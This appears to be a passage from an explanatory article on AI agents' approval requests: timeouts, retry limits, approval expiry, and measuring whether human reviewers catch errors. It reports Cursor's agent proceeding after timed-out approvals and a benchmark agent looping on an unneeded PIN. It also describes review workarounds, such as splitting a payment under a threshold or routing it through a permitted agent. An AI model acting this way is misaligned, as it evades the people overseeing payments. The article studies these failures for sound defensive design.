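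Staff gave different accounts of the problem's extent. Their explanation to DevinBaillie implies that requests to approve commands and edits were handled correctly when a connection dropped, but in a reply in *Questionnaire timeout falsely treated as “skipped”; multi-chat rollback affects other chats*, staff acknowledged that the agent could sometimes also go ahead after an approval timed out. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a staff member described the behaviour as a default that suited most users, so it isn't clear how much of it was accidental.

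The repair took more than one attempt. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, staff told a user that recent builds no longer skipped questions automatically. The user tried three cases on a June build that should have included the change, and the agent received the skip message in all three. In *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, a forum thread started by skizadi_yahoo, staff describe a later fix. The editor now keeps the connection alive while a question is waiting, and the question stays open if the connection drops anyway.

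Staff told DevinBaillie that this applied from version 3.10. They had not added the separate timeout message that several users had asked for, because a skip should now occur only when a user chooses it. They asked users to test the new version and said nobody needed to reply if it worked, so a lack of replies can't confirm that it did.

Keeping the question open is right for someone who will return to their desk. A separate message was still worth adding, because any other fault that produces an empty answer could again look like a person's choice. *AskQuestion*, another report on the forum, describes a user who submitted answers while the agent received a message that the user had interrupted the question. An open question can also cause trouble. In *Chat goes into a soft lock*, a user left one waiting overnight and had to restart Cursor the next morning before that chat would respond.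 Staff say in *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs* that they are investigating this problem.

Claude Code's 60-second timer at least came with a message that the user might be away. Cursor's message attributed a decision to someone who hadn't made one, which is worse for the agent and for anyone who later reads the record.

Common standards don't always have a label for a request that timed out. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to other software, has three responses for when a program asks a user for information: accept, decline and cancel. Cancel means that the user dismissed the question without making a choice, and none of the three means that time ran out. A developer who reports an expired question as "cancel" therefore needs to record the real reason somewhere else. *OAuth 2.0 Device Grant* (Denniss, 2019) is an older standard for signing in on devices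 such as televisions, where the user approves the sign-in on a phone or computer. It has separate error codes for a refusal and an expired request.

### Asking again

When a request expires, the agent still has an unfinished task, but sending the same request again only adds to the unread messages if nothing has changed. According to a software library's notes on Code Climate, under the sign-in standard a device may start a new request after the old one expires, but should wait for the user to act first.

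The agent should wait for new information before asking again, and what counts as new depends on how the last request ended. If a reviewer rejected the payment because the bank details looked wrong, the agent has to address that objection in its new request. If the request expired, nobody objected, so the agent may only need to wait until a reviewer is back at work. This is another reason to record rejected and expired requests separately.

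The software needs its own limit on repeated requests, because telling an agent not to repeat itself isn't enough. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that handle customer records, includes a run in which the model Grok 4.6 only had to find an order's status. The agent asked for a PIN that the task didn't require, then submitted it 18 times and got a clear refusal each time. During this loop it also found that the order had been delivered, but it kept asking for the PIN instead of reporting this. A 600-second limit ended the run. This is a single example, and the agent was repeating a login, not an approval request, but it shows that a clear refusal may not stop a loop.

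A limit also makes it harder to get a bad request approved by trying repeatedly. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve a harmful request with probability e each time they see it. After k attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If e is 10%, the chance rises to 27% after three attempts and 41% after five. The formula assumes that each reviewer decides without knowing about earlier attempts, so showing reviewers the earlier requests and their outcomes should lower the chance.

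For the supplier payment, one repeat request seems enough. If that also expires, the clerk should phone someone in finance instead of submitting a third. The software should count attempts by invoice, because otherwise the agent could reset the count by changing the amount by a penny. Joshi suggests stopping the agent's work after several refusals, but leaves the right number open, because stopping too early also cuts off good alternatives.

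Some alternatives would bypass the review. If only payments above £10,000 needed review, the agent could split the £48,000 into five payments of £9,600. It could also ask another agent that has permission to pay. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call the second workaround a confused deputy failure, in which an agent with permission carries out a request from one without it. They recommend checking the authority behind every privileged action, so that a request from another agent never counts as proof of permission.

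The rule should therefore forbid any action with the same effect, whatever method the agent uses, but it shouldn't forbid everything else. OpenAI's Codex, for example, sometimes found a safer way to continue after a denial. The finance agent could compare the new bank details with old invoices and draft a new request for the clerk, since neither moves money.

### Late answers and old approvals

Suppose the finance manager opens the message at 10:20 on Monday and presses "approve". The request has closed, so the software should show this and offer to start a new request with the current facts filled in. If the manager has typed a note about a call to the supplier, the new request should include it.

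*askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* describes a case in Cursor without such a step, where a panel of questions stayed on the screen after the agent had moved on. Submitting answers only left the chat stuck until the user pressed Stop, and the user lost anything they were typing when the time ran out.

A late refusal is different because acting on it has little downside. If the manager presses "refuse" at 10:20, the software should attach the refusal to the invoice so that anyone reviewing a new request sees the objection before deciding.

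The facts can also change after a reviewer approves a request. Suppose the clerk makes a new request, a reviewer confirms the bank details by phone and approves it, and the payment system then goes down until Thursday. An approval with no time limit would still let the payment through, even if the facts had changed by then.

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, describes a hypothetical employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Tsipursky argues that such a change should cancel the approval, and that an approval for one payment shouldn't cover a later one just because the employee is still logged in. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) proposes a record that would support this. Each approval includes the type of decision, the approver's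 role, the time, the exact version of the item and a hash (a code that changes if anyone alters the item). Approval of one item can't be used for another unless a written policy allows it.

How long should an approval last? Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate this from how close a system is to its limit and how quickly it has been moving:

T = min(M, m / v)

T is how long the approval stays valid, M is a fixed maximum, m is the distance to the limit and v is the average recent change per unit of time. Suppose somebody approves running a cold store without its backup cooler as long as the vaccines stay below 8°C. If the temperature is 5°C and has been changing by 0.5°C an hour, the approval lasts 3/0.5, or six hours. At 7°C it would last two hours.

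Shraga and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a service that assigns computing jobs. They checked each proposed action against the state of the system at the time, and again eight steps later. Depending on the system, the verdict changed for 5.3% to 48.4% of actions, including some that went from unacceptable to acceptable. Of the actions that were acceptable at first, 3.4% to 24.7% had become unacceptable. With the formula in use, only 0% to 1.8% of the actions it let through became unacceptable.

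The approvals in this comparison came from an automatic checker, so the percentages don't apply to human reviewers. Part of the improvement may also come from blocking more actions, including good ones. A time limit can't solve the whole problem, because in two of the systems the verdict had changed for nearly half the actions after a single step and changed for hardly any others after that. A sudden change can also happen faster than the formula allows for, and bank details always change suddenly.

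A time limit therefore works best together with a last check just before the action. In the design that *Faramesh* (2026) describes, a person's approval becomes one of the facts the system considers when it evaluates the action again, and doesn't start the action itself. Reid and colleagues also recommend checking authority again after a delay or a retry. An approval of the supplier payment could last until the end of the day, as long as the software confirms that the invoice is still unpaid and the account number is the one the reviewer checked before it sends the money. A five-minute limit would be safer in theory, but if the payment system took ten minutes to start, reviewers would have to approve every payment twice.

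### How to tell whether the arrangement works

One expired payment may be bad luck, so the company needs figures covering many requests. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each request, how often reviewers escalate or override, and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

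For requests that may go unanswered, five measures are especially useful, and all of them can mislead.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that a person decided | Whether anybody is answering | It includes approvals that nobody thought about |
| Expiry rate for each level of urgency | Where deadlines are too short or reviewers too few | It falls if reviewers hurry or somebody extends the deadlines |
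| Age of the oldest open request | A request that everyone has missed | It can't exceed the final deadline, even if the same payment expires again and again |
| Share of decisions in the last tenth of the time allowed | Whether the deadline is forcing decisions | Hard cases take longer, and a late reminder can also produce a rush |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Obvious or familiar errors make reviewers look better than they are |

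To calculate the share of requests that a person decided, the company should follow all requests from one week, including those still waiting, until they close. It should count decisions by an automated reviewer separately.

The expiry rate should be broken down by urgency because a large number of routine requests can hide a high rate among urgent ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests expire in a month, which is 3%. If 15 of those 30 were among the 50 urgent requests, the expiry rate for urgent requests is 30%.

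Once requests have a final deadline, the age of the oldest one is less informative. If the supplier payment expires on Monday and the clerk submits it again, the new request is a few minutes old even though the supplier has been waiting since Friday. Linking the two requests lets the company measure the whole wait.

A low expiry rate can be misleading, because hurried approvals also reduce it. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 requests a month, 50 of them harmful, and the software rejects any request that expires. The careful team lets 6% expire and catches 90% of the harmful requests it reviews, while the hurried team lets 1% expire and catches 40%. If harmful requests are as likely to expire as good ones, the careful team approves about 5 harmful requests a month and the hurried team about 30.

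*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that if people approve as a formality, the agent has more freedom in practice than its settings suggest. It recommends checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists warning signs such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated requests taking no longer than simple ones. Shorter reviews may also mean that reviewers have become more skilled or have better tools, so somebody still has to read some of the decisions.

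Signs of effort can mislead as well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people overseeing work by AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In one of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, which a company measuring only speed and confidence would have missed.

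Planted errors test reviewers' accuracy directly. The company might send reviewers an invoice with a wrong account number and see whether they notice, blocking the payment in case they approve it. Reid and colleagues also suggest using real past cases. People first decide these with plenty of time, and the company then compares their answers with those that reviewers give under a normal workload to see how much the workload reduces accuracy.

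A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The tests also take up reviewers' time, and people may start to recognise them, so the company should vary the errors and spread the tests over the year.

A test request that expires doesn't count as a catch, because the payment stopped at the deadline without anyone noticing the mistake. Expired tests are still worth recording. If most of the tests sent on Friday evenings expire, the company has found the gap in review coverage that left the supplier's request unanswered, without delaying a real payment.
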